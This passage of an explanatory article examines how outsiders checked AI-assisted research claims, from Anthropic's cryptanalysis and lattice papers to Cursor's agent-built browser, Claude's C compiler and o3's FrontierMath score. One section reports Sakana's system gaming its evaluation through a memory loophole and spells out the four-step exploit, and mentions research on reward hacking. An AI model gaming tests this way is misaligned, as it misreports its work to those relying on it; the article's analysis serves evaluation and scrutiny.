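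One published number also differs between the technical paper and Anthropic's blog post. According to the post, the work needed to break HAWK-256 fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points out that the paper's table pairs $2^{38}$ with $2^{62}$, and that another way of counting gives $2^{74}$ and $2^{52}$. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, but news reports copied the blog's figures, and only someone who opened the paper would have noticed the discrepancy.

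### A result that nobody can run

Anthropic announced a second attack on the same day, and it was much harder to check. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects most internet traffic by scrambling data in repeated rounds. AES-128 has ten rounds, and Mythos improved the best attack on a version with seven. Cryptographers study weakened versions like this to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

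The attack needs about $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the same key, which is more than anyone could ever collect. Anthropic therefore ran the complete attack only on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key, measured individual steps for the seven-round version, and calculated the rest.

Mythos produced the method in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, partly because neither was an expert in cryptography. Anthropic was much more confident about a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because running the attack recovers keys.

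Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an apparent new result from a model may not be real. He had been putting his own research questions to advanced models, and found them better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. He did not have this worry about the HAWK result, because anyone can run the code. He was less sure about the AES result, because an analysis on paper may not lead to a faster attack once somebody works out all the details.

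Even a correct AES result would need an expert to explain how large the improvement is. Anthropic described the attack as 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* notes that this compares computing time alone, which falls from $2^{99}$ to about $2^{90}$ steps. Since the attacker must still handle $2^{105}$ messages, the saving hardly helps. When Anthropic's researchers rebalanced the attack so that neither requirement dominates, its complexity was $2^{96.3}$, against $2^{99}$ for the 2013 attack, an improvement of about 6.5 times. Both the 200-to-800-fold figure and the 6.5-fold figure come from Anthropic's work, and a reader needs some background to know which one shows how much closer anyone is to breaking the cipher.

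Anthropic was unusually open about the AI's share of the AES work. It published Mythos's reasoning from the session that produced the main idea, along with the researcher's prompts, including their typing errors. It did not publish the equivalent prompts for HAWK, though readers could easily assume it did. At first the model wrote that nobody could improve on existing attacks. The researcher told it to keep trying, and at one point wrote "no we don't want to change the targets". None of the quoted prompts contains a mathematical idea, which supports the claim that Mythos found the method almost entirely by itself. Outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's choice of what to quote, but they can examine far more than if the company had only stated that the AI worked autonomously.

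### Ten signs of a wrong proof

Apon, who had checked the HAWK attack, expected that AI-generated claims would soon overwhelm human reviewers. He called for a community standard for judging them, modelled on a list that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson published in 2008, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. Aaronson wanted a quick way to decide which papers deserved a careful reading. His signs are, in paraphrase:

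1. The authors did not use TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics.
2. They don't understand the question.
3. Their approach seems to prove something much stronger, and possibly false.
4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
5. They switch to evasive wording by the end.
6. They jump into technicalities without presenting a new idea.
7. They don't build on earlier work.
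8. They fill many pages with standard material.
9. They dwell on practical consequences or philosophical implications.
10. Their techniques seem too weak for the problem.

Signs such as TeX typesetting and a good bibliography used to help reviewers judge a paper, because cranks and careless authors rarely took the trouble to write like professionals. They no longer help much, because a language model can typeset a paper perfectly and cite the right predecessors whether or not its proof is correct.

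The signs that concern the mathematics remain more useful. Misunderstanding the question is still a common failure, as in most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős problems. Reviewers can still ask whether an argument would prove too much. However, techniques that seem too weak for the problem would have been a misleading sign for the attack on HAWK. Green stressed that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics and combined tools that specialists already had. An AI can try known tools far more thoroughly than people have time to, so some genuine results will look too easy.

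In the same mailing-list discussion, Markku-Juhani Saarinen made a stricter proposal that anyone publishing AI-assisted cryptanalysis should always supply a machine-checkable proof or a working attack on a scaled-down target. The HAWK-256 result would easily meet this requirement. The AES attack is a borderline case, since its working demonstration uses a different, much smaller cipher. Saarinen's rule would save reviewers much time, because the author would do the first round of checking. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a result is new or important, and an attack on a small target may be less effective on a large one.

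A workable standard could have reviewers ask for a demonstration or formal proof first, then use a revised list of signs to choose which of the remaining papers to read.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattices that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. The most prominent describes a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. These two NIST standards are meant to withstand quantum computers. Browsers and messaging apps already use ML-KEM to agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

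Both standards use module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. Anthropic's algorithm exploits this structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly

$$n^{\,c\log n},$$

where $n$ measures the size of each structured block and $c$ depends on the number of blocks, $k$. Cryptographers had believed that the time would grow much faster as $n$ increases.

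The formula is of little use for judging real keys without a value for $c$. Both standards use $n = 256$, and the base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8. An attack would take $256^8 = 2^{64}$ steps if $c$ were 1, which is within reach of large computers today, but $2^{1024}$ steps if $c$ were 16. The reviewers therefore had to estimate how much computation an attack would actually need, and this estimate became the most useful part of the outside review.

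*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared its results with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published its assessment on the same day as the papers.

CIRG lists 21 members, including Green, Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego, and lattice specialists such as Chris Peikert, Daniele Micciancio and Vadim Lyubashevsky. They serve in a personal capacity, so the panel's statements don't commit their universities or employers. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) reports Weis's comment that the group is independent of Anthropic. The members have their own reputations to protect, but they depended on Anthropic for the material and for early access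 to it.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculates how much computation the attack would need against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's members first used AI models to help optimize the attack, and they made assumptions that favoured the attacker. Even so, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical.

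The panel also explained why the formula exaggerates the threat to these standards. The new algorithm gains its advantage as $n$ grows, but designers strengthen ML-KEM and ML-DSA by adding blocks, which increases $c$ and leaves $n$ at 256.

CIRG did not report checking the proofs. Its members called the main result Anthropic's "most prominent claim" and wrote that Anthropic "said" it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers. This is careful wording for a two-week review of several long papers. The papers came with Lean code, but Richard DeMillo pointed out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the formal versions do not match every published claim.

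The largest open question is whether improvements to the attack will make real systems easier to break. CIRG considered improvements likely in the near future but did not know whether they would have this effect. In the meantime, it recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

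Reviewers outside the panel reached similar conclusions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. He expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the results mean. NIST (2026) issued its own statement on 3 December.

CIRG also asked AI companies to share a record of all their attempts, including the schemes they could not break and the work that went into each one. This request addresses the denominator problem. Failed attacks are useful evidence in cryptography because people trust a scheme after many capable attackers have failed to break it. Three of Anthropic's four papers were encouraging in a similar way, since they strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a slower alternative to the structured lattices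 NIST chose.

### Publishing at once or reviewing in private

Anthropic published its results two weeks after sharing them, and in the meantime rumours spread that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects the internet. Charles Hoskinson, who had seen the results, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Posting it lets someone prove later that they already knew the text, and is supposed to keep the text secret until then. But Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one of the titles produced the same hash.

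Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, asked why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours started. The attack posed no immediate danger, since it requires a quantum computer that nobody has and would be impractical even with one. He also wanted to understand how the algorithm worked, which he could not do until Anthropic released the paper. Aaronson was writing before publication, and he assumed the result was correct without vouching for it.

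Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written news summary, relays a fuller account of the delay from Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results. The company planned to publish on 25 November, but moved the date to 27 November because of Thanksgiving, and then to 30 November. Drake attributed the leaks to having too many reviewers and to their use of ordinary workplace software instead of encrypted messages.

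His account also contains the best argument for the delay. Before publication, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the number of operations the attack needs from about $2^{10,000}$ to about $2^{1,000}$. Both numbers are far too large for the attack to be carried out, but such a large revision suggests that the analysis was unfinished when the reviewers first saw it. If Anthropic had published on 16 November, nobody outside the company would have had an estimate ready, and many readers would have seen only that an AI had found a fast attack on the new standards.

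The argument for confidentiality is much stronger when attackers could use a result. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government but declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

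Withholding such methods gives other organizations time to replace vulnerable systems, but it leaves the public with almost nothing to check. The statement doesn't name the affected schemes or give the computing resources an attack would need, so outside cryptographers can't tell whether "weaknesses" means a slightly smaller safety margin or a far more serious flaw. The companies' expensive change of plans suggests that they take the findings seriously, but it doesn't replace a review.

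For the lattice papers, Aaronson's position became more persuasive with each day of rumours. Anthropic could have published the title, a short summary and the reviewers' provisional cost estimate as soon as the leak became public, and released the proofs when ready. A confidential review of a result that nobody can exploit should also have a fixed end date, so that reviewers know their deadline and outsiders know when they can read the result.

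### Hundreds of papers in one day

CIRG's members had two weeks to review about 26 results in advance. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026, and the mathematicians who could judge them had no comparable time to review them before the release.

Two Anthropic researchers took almost a month to check the AES attack, learning the subject as they went. At that rate, one person would need about 50 years to check 300 papers. Specialists would work much faster, but a narrow topic may have only a handful of them, and they also have students to teach and other papers to review.

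OpenAI's algorithm for multiplying whole numbers is a good example of a result that needed a specialist reader. The method taught in school takes about $n^2$ steps for two $n$-digit numbers. In 2019 David Harvey of the University of New South Wales and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about $n \log n$, and OpenAI's algorithm needs very slightly fewer. In an October note on the algorithm, Harvey explained that mathematicians had widely believed $n \log n$ to be the best possible. No one had proved this, so the new algorithm didn't contradict any known theorem. A reader without that background might see a tiny improvement in a formula and miss that it overturned what specialists expected.

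The release's error rate can't be calculated from the errors found so far. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, which is about 1% if the release contained 300. But a mistake leads to a withdrawal only after somebody finds it, and papers about famous problems attract far more readers than the rest. The rate could be several times higher among papers that nobody has studied. Reviewers could start with the papers that came without Lean code and those whose code doesn't state the main theorem.

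Someone could estimate the error rate by choosing 30 papers at random, paying specialists to read each one in full, and publishing every verdict, including the cases where the specialist gave up. If none of the 30 contained serious errors, the share of papers with serious errors in the whole release would probably be below 10%. This would cost much less than a complete review, and readers would learn more from it than from a list of withdrawals.

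### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some claims about AI-assisted research concern a whole company rather than a single paper. On 5 November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

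Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from repeating METR's calculation. CIRG's cost estimate is easier to challenge because any cryptographer can recalculate it from the published attack.

METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed is still some evidence, because METR is an outside group that saw data the public can't see. METR also did not only repeat Anthropic's claims. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

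The estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, where success is relatively easy to measure. Many research problems are not like that, so the estimate doesn't mean that Anthropic's researchers get twice as much done, or that AI doubles the speed of science in general. Readers also can't tell how much the estimate would have changed if METR had weighed the hidden evidence differently.

Anthropic's later statement doesn't settle the matter either. On 10 November the company announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The simplest way to test METR's figure without publishing the redacted evidence would be to give a second group the same access and ask for its estimate before showing it METR's reasoning.

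## Independent replication and re-testing

Independently checking METR's estimate would require Anthropic's cooperation, but outsiders can test many other claims because developers often release the program that an AI wrote or the model that wrote it. People call almost any such check a "replication", so the word covers three different tests.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it helps to check | What it leaves open |
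|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the output | The finished program, proof or number | Whether it works, how good it is, and how much came from existing components | How much people helped, and how many attempts failed |
| Re-running the same system | The same model, prompts and tools, and enough money | The AI's share, the cost and the success rate | Whether other systems could do the same |
| Using a different system | Only the problem | Whether AI systems more generally can do this kind of work | Whether the first developer's account is accurate |

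Re-running the same system is a form of reproduction, and using a different system is a form of replication. Outsiders most often inspect the output, which requires by far the fewest resources but is neither reproduction nor replication, because nobody obtains the result again.

### Sakana AI's fast kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Sakana said the best of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the ones in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

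Users of the social network X soon timed the code themselves. One measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and avoided the correctness check in some cases, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports.

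The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a Stanford benchmark for AI-written kernels, describes a loophole of this type. It can work as follows:

1. The test program runs a trusted kernel, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory.
2. The test program assigns the same part of the memory to the new kernel's output.
3. The new kernel does nothing.
4. The test program reads the old answer, marks it correct and records a very short running time.

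A tester can close the loophole by filling the memory with meaningless values before each run. The lab also gives guidance on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. For example, a kernel that has to read 2 gigabytes on a GPU that can read 2,000 gigabytes per second needs at least a millisecond. A reported time of a hundredth of a millisecond must therefore be wrong, even if the kernel passed the correctness check.

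Even accurate timings would not have supported the claim as TechCrunch reported it, that some AI models could train up to 100 times faster. Training uses many different operations. If one kernel accounts for a tenth of training time, making it 100 times faster shortens training by just under 10%.

Sakana's mistake lasted only days because outsiders could run the kernels without the system that had written them. The underlying problem is common. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means that an AI raises its score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs by three frontier models on GPU kernels and other algorithms. Its researchers hid some tests from the agents, which let them identify programs that improved only on the visible ones. NIST advises people who evaluate AI agents to make sure that automatic scoring measures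 what they intend and is hard to game.

### A browser built by agents

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin's account of its experiments with large teams of coding agents. Lin wrote that Cursor gave the agents the goal of "building a web browser from scratch". They ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor put the code, called FastRender, online for anyone to inspect.

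Two days later, a blogger tried to compile the browser's source code into a runnable program, but the attempt stopped with 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the blogger then checked the 100 most recent versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor's post had no build instructions and did not identify a working version. The blogger proposed that a browser someone claims to have built should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

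FastRender met that standard within days. Cursor had added instructions by 19 January, and Willison followed them and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page and Willison's weblog legibly, but with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

The two testers had tried different versions, so both findings can be right. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, told Willison (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026) that Cursor had let agents introduce small errors because requiring every version to compile would have held up the work. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin conceded that the code was "perhaps rarely completely clean" and suggested a final round of repairs before a release. Cursor could have avoided much of the dispute by making those repairs before it announced the browser.

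The words "from scratch" were harder to defend. FastRender used existing libraries, almost all of them chosen by the agents. Some are ordinary choices for a new browser, such as HarfBuzz, which arranges letters into lines of text. Others do work that a browser built from scratch would be expected to do itself. Taffy calculates parts of the page layout, and QuickJS runs JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, though an agent had switched JavaScript off by the time Lin demonstrated the browser. Programmers in a forum thread with nindalf also listed the HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, an open-source browser engine.

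Lin later blamed an oversight in the instructions and reported that another run, with a list of forbidden libraries, had corrected it. The existing libraries don't account for the whole program. Willison took the display glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, which would have displayed the pages properly.

Lin also qualified Cursor's claim of autonomy. Nobody could steer the agents during a run, only stop them. But between runs, Lin and his colleagues changed the instructions as they learned what went wrong, for instance by adding time limits when the agents ignored performance. "A week without human intervention" therefore accurately describes the longest run, but it is misleading if applied to the whole project.

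Reports of the program's size differ. Lin's first post gives more than a million lines, Cursor's Jordan Topoleski told R&D World that the agents wrote about 1.3 million in six days, and Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted a figure of more than three million. The counts may cover different dates or different files. A higher line count also does not mean a better browser. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*) that Servo and another independent browser, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each.

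Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. The company, which sells software for this kind of analysis, estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star program. Truell had described the browser only as "kind of" working, and Cursor presented it as an experiment, so the low score doesn't contradict anything Cursor had claimed.

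The blogger who had failed to compile FastRender then built a different browser in three days by directing a single agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Like FastRender, the browser was written in Rust. It had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports installing it and being impressed.

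This replication supports the claim that coding agents could build a simple browser in early 2026, and does so better than Cursor's FastRender because it borrowed less code. It also makes Cursor's use of thousands of agents look less necessary. Cursor built its browser to test whether adding agents produces more useful work. To answer that, someone would have to open the same few hundred web pages in both browsers and count how many each displays correctly.

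### A C compiler built by agents

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a similar experiment and gave a much better list of its faults. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code, in this case written in the language C, into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build version 6.9 of Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including a difficult one from GCC, the standard free compiler.

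Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, also disclosed that:

- the compiler called on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs
- the demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program
- programs ran more slowly than ones from GCC with its optimizations turned off
- some projects did not compile at all.

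People also did more than the phrase "built by agents" suggests. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and tools around Claude. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he set up a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for faults in different files.

The first outside tests had mixed results. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler couldn't handle "hello world", the traditional first program, on fresh installations of two popular versions of Linux. It was searching for certain standard files in the wrong places. shbhmrzd (2026), in *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, ran a series of short programs through both compilers and got mostly identical results, including every digit of decimal calculations.

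harshanu (2026), in *CCC vs GCC*, tried Linux itself. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 missing references and produced no working kernel. This looks like a refutation of Anthropic's main claim, but the set-up was different. The compiler's documentation, *claudes-c-compiler*, lists separate options for borrowing GCC's assembler, its linker and its 16-bit code. harshanu's build used only the 16-bit option, while Anthropic's demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker too. The test confirmed Carlini's warning that Claude's own versions of these tools were still buggy.

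Timings varied even more. harshanu compiled the database program SQLite and ran 42 operations on it, while Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, used a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer.

| Tester | Test program | Speed compared with unoptimized GCC |
|---|---|---|
| harshanu | SQLite, 42 operations | 737 times slower |
| harshanu | A small program with 32 variables | 4.2 times slower |
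| Gnanasekaran | Simulator | 12% faster |

The first row alone gives the wrong idea of the compiler because one of the 42 operations took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total. Without that operation, the slowdown would have been roughly 10 to 15 times.

harshanu attributes the slow operation to a loop that repeats about a billion times, with each step taking somewhat longer than it should. That can't be the whole explanation, because a program that is ten times slower at every step is still only ten times slower after a billion steps. The GCC version finished the same operation in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion steps of any kind. Claude's version was probably taking a much longer route to the same answer, and this would point to a bug in the compiler rather than to slow code.

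Such bugs are hard to find with a fixed set of tests, especially one the agents had practised on, so random testing is better. The compiler researcher John Regehr and his group had made two tools for this, Csmith and YARPGen, which generate endless new C programs. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print. Csmith can't, so a tester compiles each program in two ways and compares the results.

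A user reported on the project's website that Claude's compiler silently gave wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then tested the compiler further with YARPGen, and whenever a program exposed a fault, cut it down to a few lines and asked Codex to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more wrong results, and neither did a similar run with Csmith.

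Zero failures in 200,000 tests means the true failure rate for programs of this kind is very probably below 1 in 60,000. That result is for the repaired compiler, to which Regehr and a second company's model had contributed. Anthropic's original compiler failed on 14% of the Csmith programs, while its published pass rate was 99%. Both figures are accurate, and the gap between them is a good reason to give outsiders something to test.

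Experts who read the code disagreed a little about what it showed. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, GCC's main rival, called the compiler a milestone but saw signs that the agents had aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) expected it to do poorly outside its test suite. Regehr's result is more favourable, since 11 fairly basic fixes were enough for the part of C his tools cover. If the agents had only tailored the compiler to its tests, it should have needed far more.

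Lattner also found nothing novel in the design, which closely followed LLVM and GCC. Carlini had called the project a "clean-room implementation", meaning that Claude had no internet access while it worked. But Lattner said the model had learned from the code of both compilers during training. The compiler uses no outside Rust libraries, so it is "from scratch" in a sense that FastRender is not, but it still draws heavily on earlier compilers. Lattner did not object to this, and noted that he had learned from GCC himself.

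### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Everyone who tested the browser and the compiler inspected a finished product. Testers can also run a model again when a company releases it. The best-known attempt involved FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems made by Epoch AI.

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The company's research chief, Mark Chen, said that other models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath and that o3 could get "over 25%" internally, with "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI published the results on 18 April 2025, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*.

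Chance can't explain the difference. If a model's true success rate on 290 problems is 10%, its measured score will usually fall between about 6% and 14%. There are three more plausible explanations, and none of them requires dishonesty:

- **The model had changed.** OpenAI said that it had tuned the released o3 for speed, as Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports.
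- **The December version had more computing power.** Chen had mentioned this at the time, though the qualification was easy to miss next to the number.
- **The problems were different.** The private set that Epoch AI uses for its published scores has a version date of 28 February 2025, two months after OpenAI's announcement. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) puts it at 290 problems.

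OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark made some people less willing to accept an innocent explanation. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this clearly enough. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a verbal promise, so the separate problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI were the more useful safeguard.

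Epoch AI re-ran a system also called o3, but the model, the computing power and the problems had probably all changed since the 25% result. The new result of 10% therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the 25%, but 10% was the right figure for anybody deciding whether to use the released o3.

Both scores are now dated, as is the Sakana episode from two months earlier. Newer OpenAI models had already surpassed o3 when Crouse's report appeared. FrontierMath has since added a fourth tier of 50 problems, 48 of them private. By November 2026 AI models were proving famous conjectures, so an o3 score from 2025 doesn't show what AI models can now do in mathematics.

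### Is RSA-896 a replication of RSA-260?

Stephen Weis, who factored RSA-896, and Eric Lu worked at different companies and used different models, but both had an AI agent help adapt CADO-NFS for GPUs.

The second success is good evidence that agents can help with such work. It involved a different person, a different model and a larger number, so neither some special strength of Devin nor Lu's personal skill with factoring software can explain both results.

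The two efforts were not fully independent, however. CADO-NFS was already a proven program, since the team that set the 2020 record had used it (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). It would therefore be hard to count Weis's project as a replication under the ACM's strict definition. Weis also had the advantage of knowing that somebody had just succeeded.

Weis is unlikely to have copied the details from Lu. Weis had the factors on 19 September. If Claude's ten-day computation ended that day, it began around 9 September, the day Lu published his technical account, and the GPU version must have been largely ready by then.

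The factorization of RSA-896 is much weaker evidence for the rest of Lu's account. It doesn't show how Lu and Devin divided the work, and Weis could have succeeded even if Lu's estimate of the cost were badly wrong. Two successes also don't establish a success rate, since an engineer whose agent failed to speed up CADO-NFS would have had little reason to announce it. Lu's factorization of RSA-270 in November suggests that his GPU methods were reliable, but the published entry for it doesn't mention an agent.

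The factorization of RSA-896 replicates the general claim that a coding agent can help an engineer adapt CADO-NFS to GPUs. Nobody has repeated either of the two computations, and there is little reason to, because the factors are already certain. A better experiment would test the agents by giving ten fresh copies of Devin or Claude the original software and the same short instructions, then measuring how fast each modified version factors a much smaller number. This would show how often an agent succeeds and how much help it needs, using a tiny fraction of the computation required for a record.

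### Why people rarely re-run AI work

Outside researchers often can't get access to the model that produced a result. Anthropic found its attack on HAWK with a model it had not released, and the version of o3 that scored 25% was probably never sold. Companies also replace their public models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones. A team that wants to repeat a two-year-old experiment may have to use a newer model, and a success with that model would be little evidence about the original result.

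Even with the right model, a single re-run is weak evidence, because language models give different answers to the same prompt. If an agent completes a task one time in five, five re-runs will all fail about a third of the time. A tester would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Repeating Carlini's compiler project 14 times would cost about $280,000 at the price he reported.

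FastRender would be far more expensive to replicate, and few universities would spend the money to check a company's blog post. Software Improvement Group relays an estimate that FastRender's agents consumed 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

Missing prompts also make replication harder. Lin wrote that prompts mattered more than the models or the software that coordinates the agents, but his first post did not include them. His later post quotes some instructions and explains which kinds worked. Carlini published the short script that restarts Claude after each task, but not the file of instructions the script gives Claude. Someone who tried either experiment again and failed couldn't tell whether the original claim was exaggerated or the new prompts were worse.

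Researchers also get little credit for repeating other people's work. Much of the evidence about the browser and the compiler comes from bloggers who were curious or annoyed. Regehr did not originally intend to share his tests. Such volunteers tend to choose famous claims, so a company's less prominent results may never be re-tested.

The ACM's badges were meant to encourage authors to release their code and data, but they apply to published papers, and companies usually announce AI-assisted results in blog posts. A good minimum for these posts would be the three things embedding-shapes found missing from Cursor's: a specific working version of the program, instructions for building it, and a demonstration that other people can repeat. Providing all three would take an engineer perhaps an afternoon.

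Re-running the agents requires more, including the exact model version, the full prompts and the number of earlier attempts. A company that considers its prompts a trade secret could still let an outside group run them several times on a smaller task and publish every outcome. In laboratory science, a second team also needs the same materials and instruments.

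## Compute and cost figures from a single source

Nobody has repeated Eric Lu's factorization of RSA-260, so the public knows how much computing it took only because he reported it. A figure is single-source when every later text takes it, directly or indirectly, from one author's statement. Most compute and cost figures for AI-assisted results are single-source. Outsiders can often check whether such a figure is plausible, but first they need to know what its units mean.

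### Core-years, GPU-years and operations

A core-year is the work that one core, an independent calculating unit in an ordinary processor, does in a year of continuous running. A GPU-year is the work that a whole graphics processor does in a year. Both amounts depend on the machine. Heinrichs and Januszewski report that their program, which runs entirely on GPUs, factors RSA-100 in 51 seconds on an H100, a powerful Nvidia data-centre chip, and in 40 minutes on a small GPU. For that task, an H100 does as much work in a year as the small GPU does in 47 years.

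Converting GPU-years into core-years is even harder. Another program factored RSA-100 in 108 seconds on 32 server cores, so the H100 was equivalent to about 68 of those cores. A different task, or a better program for either machine, would change the ratio. In one step of the number field sieve, a single GPU could serve from 3 to 10 quad-core processors of the same model, according to *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*.

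The word "core" also has two meanings. Heinrichs and Januszewski used 1,081,344 "CUDA cores" to factor RSA-155, which is the number in 64 H100 GPUs. A CUDA core is a simple arithmetic unit that can't run a program by itself, so a reader who equates it with a core of an ordinary processor will greatly overestimate the computing power used.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form that allows fractions. AI researchers use FLOPs to compare training runs on different chips because they measure the amount of computation independently of how long it takes. FLOPs are a poor measure of factoring work because sieving is mostly whole-number arithmetic and fetching data from memory.

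Factoring researchers argued about units long before they used GPUs. In the 1990s they often gave their totals in MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a machine that executes a million instructions per second. The team that factored RSA-155 in 1999 added up 35.7 years of processor time on about 300 workstations and PCs, and converted this to roughly 8,000 MIPS-years. This implies an average speed of 224 million instructions per second per machine, although an instruction may do more on one type of processor than on another.

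The 8,000 MIPS-year figure also covered only the sieving. The linear algebra took more than nine days on one processor of a Cray supercomputer, and more small workstations would not have replaced a machine that could hold the whole matrix in memory. Robert Silverman of RSA Laboratories criticized the MIPS-year as a unit that year in *Exposing the Mythical MIPS Year*.

MIPS-years were also a poor guide to how hard a number was to factor. Factoring RSA-129 took about 5,000 MIPS-years in 1994. Two years later, sieving for RSA-130, which is one digit longer, took an estimated 500, because the team used the number field sieve instead of the older quadratic sieve.

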